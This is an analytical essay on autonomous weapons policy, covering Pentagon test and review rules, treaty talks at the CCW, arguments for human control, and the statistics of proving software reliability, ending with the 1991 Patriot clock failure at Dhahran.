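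Borrowed approvals are also riskier for security than for safety. If a gun did not explode in the Navy's trials, it probably won't in the Army's. But a clean result from a cyber-attack trial becomes less reliable as attackers learn new methods, even if the weapon hasn't changed. Officials can order a fresh review when one is needed if a newly discovered method of attack counts as a material change. Otherwise, they may keep relying on an approval after the reasons for it no longer hold.

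### Project Agincourt and the test office

On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. The project's leaders want the command to start work by 1 October 2027 and plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

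Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that congressional support for the plan in this year's defence bill is doubtful. The president could create the command without a new law, according to the National Law Review, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and its special powers over budgets and purchases might need legislation. Meanwhile, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems by the 2028 financial year.

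In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, project leaders Owen West and Max Strasiser promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity, and say that nobody will declare a system ready on paper. This is a good answer to the concern that moving quickly means buying weapons without evidence that they work, because a drone that keeps crashing will do badly in an exercise whatever its documents say. But a drone with a hidden security hole will perform as well as a secure one until an enemy uses the hole. To find it earlier, somebody has to attack the drone deliberately, preferably somebody whose career does not depend on fielding it.

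The Pentagon's operational test office is meant to provide that independence. It oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports the results separately from the officials who buy the weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

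Each service has its own testers, so some of the central office's work may well have duplicated theirs. The cuts alone don't prove that trials have become worse. But under the 2023 directive, this office decides whether a software change requires new trials, and faster updates will mean more such decisions for fewer people. The department is also short of safety staff elsewhere. Its responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest, KJZZ reported.

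The new organisations may take over some of the testing. The National Law Review expects a joint task force for autonomous warfare to handle operational testing as well as training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the operators should find practical faults quickly, but they would answer to an organisation whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons.

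### Incidents that an enemy wants to happen

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) gave a reason to worry more about attacks than accidents. American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory. If an autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that ally might withdraw the permission. An adversary therefore has a motive to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon has fielded hastily.

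Suppose the searching drone flies from a base in an allied country. An enemy could shoot down that one drone, but might get the whole base closed by tricking the drone into bombing a school bus. The trick needs to work only once, and the enemy can choose the place and time.

Gallego cites no case in which this has happened, but he asks in his letter whether the department has studied the possibility. The incentive he describes is real, and the attack would not require control of the weapon's computers. His criticism of haste is harder to assess. A slower review would help only if testers looked for this kind of weakness, and they could spend a year testing ordinary reliability without finding one.

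He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that this has always been so under Directive 3000.09. This is a poor description of the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons if they pass review.

Having a person decide wouldn't necessarily prevent the incident either, because the enemy may be able to fool that person with the same false information. Wrong data can mislead people even when no enemy has planted it. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck a girls' school that they had labelled a military site, reportedly because their data were out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV.

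Supporters of speed have better replies. NSPM-11 requires agencies to assure security as well as function, and it lists adversarial attacks among the incidents they must prepare for. A base that lacks modern defences is also vulnerable, and a successful drone attack on it could turn the host country against the American presence too. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible changes to the directive worried him less because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That trust is more reassuring about accidents than about Gallego's scenario, in which an enemy exploits a drone that may have been reliable until then.

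### Notifying Congress of waivers

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver of the reviews under Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. The main notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex.

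The law makes it harder for an emergency waiver to continue unnoticed. It adds little delay because the department can field the weapon first and report afterwards, but this also means the law doesn't prevent an unsafe weapon from going into use. Congress may learn of the waiver weeks after the first attack, and the law gives it no power to cancel the waiver.

The rule also applies to any successor to the directive, so replacing the 2023 text would not end it. But if the new text exempted more weapons from senior review, those weapons would need no waiver and Congress would receive no notice. The Department of War's AI strategy may have opened another gap by creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law. The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear whether the board could set aside the directive's reviews, or whether doing so would count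 as a waiver "under" the directive.

The Senate's version of the next defence bill would go further, according to NOTUS. It would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Incident reports could also show how long each fault lasted and whom it harmed, which would help test the claim that soldiers find and fix faults faster than reviewers do.

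## The case for a human stop and for binding limits

Testers try to make failures rare, and people who favour fast fielding expect soldiers to find the remaining faults quickly. A third group assumes some failures will get past both, so they care most about how much harm a weapon can do before somebody regains control. Some of them want a person to approve or supervise each attack. Others want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Many people support both measures, but the arguments for them differ. Paul Scharre, who set out the argument for human approval or supervision in detail, did not call for a ban.

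### How much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says an autonomous system fails whenever it stops behaving as its operator intended, whether the cause is a hacker, a bug, a change in the surroundings or the operator's own mistake. The risk depends on the probability of a failure and the damage the weapon can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. Multiplying the two gives the expected damage.

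The second part depends on what the weapon carries, what it attacks, how fast it attacks, how far it can travel and how long a correction takes. A small drone with a pistol could do far less harm than an intercontinental bomber carrying 18 tonnes of bombs, even if both were fully autonomous.

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons. Two can attack only once: a missile aimed at a radar that a person has chosen, and a munition that circles over a wide area and selects a radar itself. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. If all four have the same fault and mistake an airport's radar for a military one, the missile and the munition can each hit one wrong radar. The semi-autonomous drone needs approval for each attack, so an operator who sees the first mistake can prevent the second. The fully autonomous drone can keep attacking until it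 runs out of missiles.

A human stop is attractive mainly because the operator doesn't need to know what went wrong. Programmers can write checks only for failures they have thought of, but a person who sees a drone bomb a tractor can call it back whatever the cause. In Scharre's best example of an unforeseen failure, eight American F-22 fighters were on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. The line's location was well known, but testers had not discovered what the software would do there.

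Scharre also cites estimates that rigorous testing can, in some cases, cut coding errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at those rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but nobody could identify the important ones in advance.

A human stop also reduces risk when nobody knows how likely a failure is. Suppose a faulty drone fires 20 missiles at the wrong targets unless somebody intervenes. An operator who can always stop it after the first missile cuts the expected damage by 95%, whether the fault occurs on one flight in 100 or one in 100,000. The searching drone described earlier carries only two bombs, so the same operator could prevent at most one bomb's worth of damage. A human stop is therefore most useful on weapons that carry a lot of ammunition.

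The benefit shrinks if the cause of the failure also prevents the operator from intervening. If that happened in 5% of failures, the 20-missile drone would fire an average of 1.95 missiles per failure instead of one, and if it happened in half of them, the average would be 10.5. An enemy will try to raise that percentage towards 100%, for instance by jamming the radio while spoofing the navigation.

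Jamming prevents a semi-autonomous weapon's next attack, because the weapon needs an operator's approval first. A supervised weapon keeps firing when jammed, because the operator's order to stop can't reach it. Neither arrangement helps much against an intruder in the ground station, whose orders look genuine.

### Normal accidents and the reply to them

Scharre thinks better testing can reduce these risks but never eliminate them. He bases this on the theory of "normal accidents", which the American sociologist Charles Perrow developed in a 1984 book of that name after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

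Perrow was interested in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little time to stop or improvise. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The controls had sent the valve a signal to close, which turned off a light on the control panel, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from a system's design, not because they happen often.

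He also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on their operators. Operators on the spot must be free to work out what is happening because the systems are complex, but they must also carry out drilled procedures at once because the systems are tightly coupled.

An autonomous weapon can have both properties. The searching drone might take only seconds to go from recognising a vehicle to bombing it, and its map, camera and software can interact in ways that no tester tried. In war, an enemy will also be looking for the combinations the designers missed. Requiring approval before each attack loosens the coupling by giving a person time to think.

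The main reply comes from research on high-reliability organisations. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, that ran dangerous, complex systems with very few serious accidents. They credited this record to constant training, people checking each other's work, a willingness to report mistakes, and letting whoever sees a problem act on it. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. A defence official might argue that a navy that can run an aircraft carrier safely can also run autonomous weapons safely.

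The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the high-reliability theory to do well, but found enough near-accidents to conclude that Perrow's theory fitted better. Optimists can still point out that none of these near-accidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

Neither theory gives an accident rate. "Inevitable over a long enough time" could mean next year or in 300 years, which makes Perrow's claim hard to refute and of little use in deciding whether to buy a particular drone. But the high-reliability research is also of limited help to supporters of autonomous weapons. The carriers were safe largely because many experienced people stood close to the danger and could stop it, and a drone searching for targets alone behind enemy lines has no such people around it.

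### Supervisors who trust the machine too much

A human stop works only if the human notices that something is wrong. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that automating a job also takes away the practice its human supervisor needs to take over when the machine fails. Critics of human supervision often cite the shootdowns of 2003, when American crews failed to stop their Patriot air-defence systems from attacking friendly aircraft.

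A person may not be a reliable backup for an automated system, because taking over can make things worse. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. They identified the problem within 11 seconds, while the plane was still flying normally. Then they misread what the plane was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames this partly on poor displays and automation that the crew could not understand.

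He accepts much of the objection. A steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a self-driving car at motorway speed, in his words, "merely the illusion of control". He also excludes approvals that are only a formality. He claims only that people can often limit a failure even when they cannot prevent it. An operator who trusts the drone too much may let it bomb one tractor, but will probably stop it before it bombs a second if the screen shows a wrecked tractor. If the screen shows only the label "armoured vehicle destroyed", the operator may approve the next attack too.

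A rule that a person must approve each attack achieves little unless that person has enough time and independent information to refuse. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian article based largely on The Guardian's reporting. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams share such work, so the average doesn't prove that anybody rushed a decision.

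### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

Scharre leaves armies to weigh the human stop against its military disadvantages, which are large under heavy jamming. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no radio link to an operator flew into Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, its software chose what to attack, most likely the propane tanks at a petrol station. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. A pilot might have missed too, so the case doesn't show that a person would have saved them, but no operator could try to stop the drone once it was in the air.

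Campaigners conclude that armies will not limit themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft clauses for the last two. One would prohibit any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus carrying troops would not qualify, because it may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

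The organisation finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon that targets people would not risk attacking civilians, wounded soldiers or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

These limits would reduce the damage from many accidents. A drone that recognises only warships and flies only over the open sea has few chances to kill civilians by mistake. The limits would protect less against an intruder, who can load a different target list if the drone accepts one. Designers could make that harder by building the limits into separate hardware, but the ICRC's two clauses do not require this.

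The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses malfunctions more directly, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unpredictable. Scharre thinks people misuse the word. A complex weapon may behave predictably in most conditions, but nobody can check all of them. A treaty would therefore have to define how much checking is enough, and the Pentagon's reviewers have the same problem with "sufficient confidence".

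Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, A News reports. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the campaign asked states to turn the group's draft clauses on testing and preventing harm into legal requirements. Acheson (2026) had similarly complained in January, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that testing, legal reviews and training were only recommendations.

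In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) sees a gap in accountability. International criminal law generally requires intent, so prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose drone killed people unforeseeably while nobody was watching. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators had chosen a category of target, not a specific victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Unlike a ban on certain targets, liability would give manufacturers a reason to look for faults and security holes before a sale.

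The weak point of all these proposals is enforcement, because an autonomous drone can have the same hardware as a semi-autonomous one. Investigators could tell what the Zaporizhzhia drones were doing because their computers were not encrypted. An army that wanted to hide a breach could encrypt the computers in future drones, which is good security practice anyway. A treaty could still influence what governments buy openly and train their soldiers to use.

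### Anthropic's refusal

One AI supplier has set its own limit on autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule the weapons out permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a contractor should not dictate the Pentagon's lawful use of a product.

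Better models could in principle remove Anthropic's objection, so it is closer to a strict test reviewer's than to the Red Cross's. The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not companies, should decide military policy. However, "all lawful purposes" is a broad permission when the department's directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review.

A refusal like this has limited effect because small attack drones don't need a large commercial model. Software trained to recognise a single class of object can run on a cheap computer.

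### What the international texts say about hacking and deactivation

In 2019 the parties to the convention adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, cybersecurity against "hacking or data spoofing", and the risk that terrorists will get hold of them. Another makes risk assessment part of design, testing and deployment. The principles are not binding, and a government could claim to have followed the first of these two if it considered hacking but did nothing to prevent it.

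The expert group then spent 2024 to 2026 on a more detailed text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, has no clause on cybersecurity. The closest clause calls on states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention. This guards against software that rewrites its orders but does little against an intruder, because an intruder's changes are also human intervention.

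The draft does not guarantee a human stop, because it tells states to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition with no radio receiver would satisfy the clause if it blew itself up after an hour, although nobody could recall it during that hour. This concession may be sensible, because an enemy can also try to use a remote off switch.

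The draft also called for tests that include realistic simulations, limits on the duration, area and number of attacks, and efforts to reduce automation bias "as much as possible". One clause would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. An army that knew anyone could command its drones could hardly claim to meet that standard, though it could do so in good faith if it had not found the security flaw.

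By July 2026 the text had become stricter. According to the ICRC, it required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The group then weakened the text in its last week. The chair explains in *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, that he removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because some delegations would not accept the treaty-like word "shall" and others feared that "should" would dilute existing duties.

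More cuts followed before the group adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the removal of language on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability to American and Russian pressure. *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, says the two delegations also removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

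According to the chair's summary in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the adopted text still requires control and human judgment, includes accountability measures, and bases its steps to reduce risk on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But Türkiye put on record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control, or as obliging anyone to share source code or training data. Without access to the code, outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a weapon was secure.

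The US directive is more specific about unauthorised interference than the December draft, so making that draft binding as written would have added little protection against hackers. It would have protected more against accidents, mainly through its limits on time, area and number of attacks.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, and campaigners wanted this done within a year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, argued that states should act before the weapons became entrenched in military practice.

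Support had been growing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that by November about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of these three could block a treaty.

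Early on 21 November, after all-night talks, the parties agreed on a compromise. An expert group has two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

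Russia led the opposition. Its delegate argued in September that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control. Antena 3 reports that in November diplomats accused the Russians of stalling but said the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The United States would not commit to a binding treaty, although its delegates said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons that week. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Iran and Ukraine were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

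Supporters could negotiate a separate treaty, as governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions did in 2008. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's count, 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. A separate treaty could move faster, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

### Five questions of fact

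Some of the disagreement between the three views is about principle. A person who thinks that no machine should ever choose a human target will not change their mind because a weapon does well in trials. But much of it depends on five factual questions:

- Can testing show that malfunctions are rare enough? If it can, a senior review is a sensible way to decide which weapons to field. If it can't, people in a hurry will call long trials a waste of time, and people who want a human stop will refuse to rely on trials alone.
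- Can defenders keep intruders out of the weapon's computers? A person's approval is worth little if an intruder can forge it, and quick updates are dangerous if an intruder can send one.
- Can sensors and learned software withstand deception? A human supervisor helps here only by seeing something that the enemy has not also faked.
- Does a link to the operator protect the weapon or expose it? Anyone who wants to recall a weapon after launch needs a link, but an enemy may jam it or break in through it.
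- How far would one fault or one intrusion spread? An army can put up with losing a drone now and then. If the same fault could turn a whole fleet against the wrong targets, even a very small probability of failure might be too high, and limits on how many weapons an army can launch at once would make more sense.

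## Can testing show that malfunctions are rare enough?

Testers would learn within days if the searching drone attacked the wrong target on one sortie in ten, but a drone that did so on one sortie in 10,000 could pass every trial the Army is likely to fly and still kill people in service. The usefulness of testing therefore depends on how much evidence it takes to rule out a fault that rare, and whether anybody can collect it before the software changes.

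### How engineers rate a hazard

Long before a weapon's first flight, American engineers list the ways it could hurt people, following *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. They rate each hazard by severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and by probability, from frequent to improbable, with a further level, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. The two ratings together give the level of risk, and the higher it is, the more senior the official who has to accept it.

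This works quite well for mechanical parts. Engineers can use the strength of the metal and the history of similar latches to estimate how often the latch on a bomb rack might open on the ground. But a program doesn't wear out. Any fault in it is there from the first day and does nothing until a particular input triggers it. According to the standard, as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware".

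Engineers therefore sort software into five categories by how much control it has. With its radio down, the searching drone's attack software would be in the top category, "autonomous", because nobody could prevent a wrong release. If an operator had to approve every attack, the same software would probably be two categories lower. The category and the severity of the hazard together determine the minimum checks. At the strictest level, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. One level down, they don't have to analyse the code. Relaxing the checks because an operator approves each attack is reasonable only if the operator really examines each target instead of approving whatever appears on the screen.

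This procedure specifies how thoroughly engineers should look for faults, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. Some safety engineers assume in their calculations that the software will fail, then ask what else would prevent the accident. A drone searching alone may have no other safeguard.

In its contract language on software reliability, the US Department of Defense (2023) says contractors should consider failures such as taking an irreversible action, carrying out a function at the wrong time and ignoring a command. But it accepts that finding every root cause during development and testing is a challenge in very large systems, because time and money are limited.

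### Simulation and trials

Simulation usually comes first because it is cheap. Engineers can run the drone's software through thousands of simulated searches overnight, varying the weather, the vehicles and the radio conditions. In developmental trials, they fly the real drone on a range and check it against its specification. In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions resembling battle, which helps show whether the specification was any good. Testers repeat some of these tests after each change, as Directive 3000.09 requires.

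Simulations and field trials can both mislead. A simulator contains only what its programmers thought to include, so it would have missed the F-22's problem with the International Date Line unless somebody had already suspected it. Trials on a range may use too few kinds of vehicle and too little clutter. *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding's study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile-defence systems can need very different software settings for field tests and for real use. In that case, the testers have not tested the configuration that soldiers will use in combat.

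### What clean sorties can prove

Suppose the drone has the same probability p of attacking a wrong target on every sortie, and the sorties are independent. The probability of n sorties in a row without a mistake is then (1 − p)^n. Testers who have just seen n clean sorties can ask how large p could be without making such a record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means less than 5%, the limit is where

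(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

To show that the drone makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 sorties, testers need about 30,000 sorties without a mistake. A programme of 200 such sorties shows only that the rate is below 1.5%, or about one in 67. If the drone makes a single mistake during testing, and the testers keep counting without changing the software, they need about 47,000 sorties in all. Even a drone ten times better than required, with a true rate of one mistake in 100,000 sorties, would have about a 26% chance of making at least one in 30,000.

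An army could do this testing for a small drone. Fifty drones flying four sorties a day with dummy bombs would finish in 150 days. The testing is not feasible for a large missile, because every flight destroys the missile.

If the drone's sorties last an hour, a target of one malfunction in 10,000 sorties is in the range that *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calls moderate reliability, where testing can work. This 1993 paper by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, makes the best-known argument that testing cannot show that malfunctions are rare enough, but it concerns much stricter targets, such as one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running 10,000 copies of such a system at once would expect to wait 114 years to see a single failure. The paper uses "infeasible" for failure rates below one in ten million per hour. Littlewood's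 *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Whether a rate of one unintended engagement per 10,000 sorties is low enough depends on how much the army flies. At that rate, a fleet that flies a million sorties a year would have about 100 unintended engagements a year. If a government wanted no more than one every ten years, it would need a rate of one in ten million, and testers would need 30 million sorties without an unintended engagement to show it.

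The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem than its arithmetic. It assumes that trials are independent, but 30,000 flights over the same few ranges are not. If they amount to 300 different situations repeated 100 times each, and the software does the same thing every time, they provide little more evidence than 300 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The formula also assumes that test conditions are similar to wartime conditions.

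Simulation avoids the cost of flying real sorties. If a simulator could run a one-hour sortie in a minute, 100 computers would finish 30,000 sorties in five hours. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can establish very low failure rates for systems that receive inputs rarely. However, the drone's camera supplies many images a second, and someone still has to check whether each decision was right. The 3/n limit would also apply only to mistakes made in simulation, and the simulator may leave out whatever causes mistakes in the real world.

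### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, 30,000 sorties without a malfunction are evidence only about the version of the software used in them. Testers must start the count again for each new version unless engineers can show that the changes don't affect the attack software. If new enemy jammers force an update every eight weeks, testers would have to fly more than 500 sorties a day to repeat the full test each time.

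A repair has the same effect. Suppose the drone bombs a tractor on its 25,000th trial sortie and the engineers correct the fault. The repaired drone is probably better, but it has not yet flown any sorties without a malfunction. Reliability growth models are an attempt to use some of the evidence from before the repair. They extrapolate from how quickly failures became rarer as engineers removed earlier bugs to estimate how often the repaired program will fail.

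Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program to project how its failure rate would fall as engineers repaired bugs. The program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on fewer than 0.1% after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion missions, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. One failure in 10,000 missions is far easier to reach, but the projection still assumes that the trend continues, which it won't if a repair introduces a new fault.

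After updating conventional code, engineers can often still rely on much of their earlier testing. If an update changes only the map display and leaves the attack code identical, most of the old evidence should still count, provided the two parts really are separate. That argument is harder to make for a neural network, because retraining can change numbers throughout it. A network that has learned to recognise a new model of tank may have become worse at recognising tractors, and engineers can only find out by testing it on tractors again.

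### How to manage with fewer flights

Ashmore, who worked at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers should measure software reliability where they can. Ashmore shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but doubts that it is practical in every such case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

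Testers can avoid many flights by staging rare situations. Suppose a snow-covered tractor turns up on one sortie in 500. If the drone leaves the tractor alone in all 300 staged encounters, testers can be 95% confident that it would attack fewer than 1% of such tractors, which means fewer than one mistaken attack on a tractor per 50,000 sorties. Waiting for 300 of them to turn up by chance would take about 150,000 sorties. Staging is probably the most efficient way to test, but it works only if somebody has thought of the situation and knows roughly how often it occurs.

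Reviewers can also take into account what they knew before the trials. Suppose they are 90% sure that the drone has no serious fault, and think that if it has one, it will cause a mistake on one sortie in 10,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability with new evidence, then implies that about 7,500 clean sorties, a quarter of the usual number, would make them 95% sure that the drone is sound. But reviewers who were 95% sure at the start would need no trials at all. The initial confidence therefore needs a good basis, such as a long record with nearly identical software, rather than a manufacturer's assurance.

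Formal verification can provide some of that confidence. Engineers might prove that the decision logic never releases a bomb while the list of protected sites is missing. But they cannot formally prove that the recognition network never mistakes a tractor for a tank, because nobody can write down exactly what every tractor looks like in a picture.

Engineers can get more out of a proof by applying it to a run-time monitor that is much simpler than the software it watches. Suppose trials show that the attack software tries to release a bomb outside the search area on fewer than one sortie in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 sorties without such an attempt. Suppose too that a proof and a careful review leave engineers 99% sure that the monitor is flawless. If any flaw in the monitor is unrelated to when the attack software goes wrong, the chance of a bomb falling outside the area is below one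 in 100,000 per sortie. This is a strong argument against the claim that only flying can produce a failure rate. But the monitor wouldn't stop the software from bombing a tractor inside the search area, because it can't recognise tractors either.

Writing the program several times and taking a vote among the versions is less effective than it sounds. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. A vote would almost always have been right if the versions had failed independently, but several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult.

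### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was supposed to protect the area but never fired. The congressional auditors' report, GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them short. In the 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, Skeel calculates that the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095, or roughly one part in a million. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds.

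A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. Once the radar had detected a possible missile, the computer predicted where it would be next and examined only a small window around that point. If the missile was outside the window, the computer did not track it. GAO calculated how far the window would move:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
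| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the shift was large enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone shouldn't have mattered. The computer needed only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times were wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors would cancel. But to cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the partly corrected program failed where the old one had worked.

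The coding fault became fatal because of how the Army used the battery. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move around Europe and run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place and ran for days. Switching it off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a restart every few hours would have made the fault harmless. With correct code, the clock would not have drifted even after 100 hours. The coding error and the deployment error together left the barracks undefended, and the crew had no clear instruction that would have prevented this.

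On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's project office received Israeli data showing that the window moved by 20% after eight hours. Since the shift grew steadily and the battery lost its target at 50%, a simple calculation would have given the limit of 20 hours. Nobody did it, because officials assumed that American crews didn't run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February against "very long run times", without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

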